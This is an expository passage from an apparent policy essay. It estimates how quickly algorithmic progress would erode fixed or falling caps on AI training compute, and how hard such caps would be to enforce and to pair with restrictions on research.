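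**No effect on research.** Researchers need compute for experiments, so a cap might slow the progress that erodes it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. In their model, algorithms improve faster when developers spend more compute on experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a while the two effects settle into a simple rule:

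growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic. If experiment compute grew half as fast, log *g* would also halve, so *g* would fall from the estimated 3.5 to about 1.9. Effective compute under a fixed cap would then take 3.7 years to rise tenfold instead of 1.8. If experiment compute stopped growing, *g* would drift towards 1.

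The model leaves out researchers' labour, whether human or automated. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the kind of feedback loop Forethought describes. They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and found that the length of task an AI model can complete rises with training compute at a similar rate in both. That result supports the link between compute and ability, but doesn't test the claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

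A cap on single training runs also does little to limit experiment compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete about eight runs of 10^24 FLOP every day without breaking MIRI's prohibition limit, provided inspectors approved them. The slowdown would come only if governments also limited total chips or refused many of the runs, or if companies stopped buying chips because they couldn't use them for larger models.

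*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the compute behind 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Either a ceiling equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the improvements.

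Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He notes that his count may be too low because papers rarely report failed experiments, later teams often spend more compute confirming that a method works in large models, and he could not include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI. Researchers' compute use is also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a cap at that level might begin to matter.

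*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI guest post by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, instead concludes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that an important method may look unimpressive in small tests.

The two findings are compatible if good ideas take little compute to invent but a lot to recognise. In that case, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would have little effect on research at first, because it would still allow a test 25,000 times larger than all the experiments in the Transformer paper. A cap that had fallen to 10^22 FLOP or below would have a larger effect. Progress might then slow as the limit fell, in which case the limit would not have to fall as fast as the table of cuts suggests.

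### When the limit reaches ordinary hardware

The main objection to a falling limit is that governments will soon be unable to enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. At *g* = 3, the same result took only about 1,000 two years later, so inspectors trying to detect such training have to monitor far more of the world's chips, and the problem is much worse at faster rates.

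| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed after two years for a run that needs 10,000 today | 1,100 | 280 | 39 | 3 |
| Years until one H100 can do the work of the 16 that MIRI leaves unmonitored | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Years until one H100 could break a limit falling from 10^24 within a year of computing | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A chip of this kind costs around $30,000, so by then an individual could afford to break the rule. These figures do not include improvements in chips, which would make the dates earlier.

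*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware will together cut the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 FLOP from over $150 million at the time to $1 million by 2028. With the hardware trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a 150-fold fall in cost takes 3.5 years at *g* = 3 (about the same as that estimate), 2.4 years at *g* = 6, and 1.6 years at *g* = 16. *Certified Safe* treats the falling cost as a reason to raise the threshold, since otherwise the agency would have to regulate anybody with a few chips, but this argument suits an approval process better than a ban.

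Large data centres would remain easy to find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He is much less sure that governments could find small clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or shrinking the permitted clusters, but admits that smaller clusters would mean more intrusive tracking. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

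Supporters of a cap reply that governments can slow the fall by restricting research. Such restrictions could help a great deal, because the time in which a fixed limit loosens, or a falling one drops, by a given factor is inversely proportional to log *g*. Halving log *g* would double that time. Cutting *g* from 16 to 4, for example, would mean that the falling limit reached 10^22 after 3.3 years instead of 1.7. For a fixed 10^24 limit to keep models below Grok 4's level for twenty years, roughly the length of halt that some of the proposals call for, *g* could not exceed about 1.36.

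That is a very demanding target. Barnett believes that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He may be overstating the urgency if *g* = 3, since effective compute would rise only 1.3-fold in three months, but at *g* = 16 effective compute would double in that time. Research restrictions would be hard to enforce, because researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its secret research programmes. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. Verification depends on having few top researchers to track. If AI systems did the research, inspectors would have to find out what people were using those systems for, which Scher expects to be much harder.

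In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that both of his caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant over the next decade, but says this "does not mean we should give up". He thinks the plan would gain valuable time and put people in a much better position to avoid catastrophe. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* similarly pairs a falling threshold with investment in safety research during the delay.

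The strength of this reply depends on how many years the cap provides and whether researchers can use them. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. MIRI's fixed limit would keep new models below Grok 4's level for five years only if *g* stayed under about 3.5. If the underlying rate is 16, research restrictions would have to remove more than half of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, for the limit to last even five years. Barnett notes that nobody can verify that every copy of a catastrophically dangerous model is gone, so if somebody trained one in the meantime, governments would have to monitor everyone who might run it.
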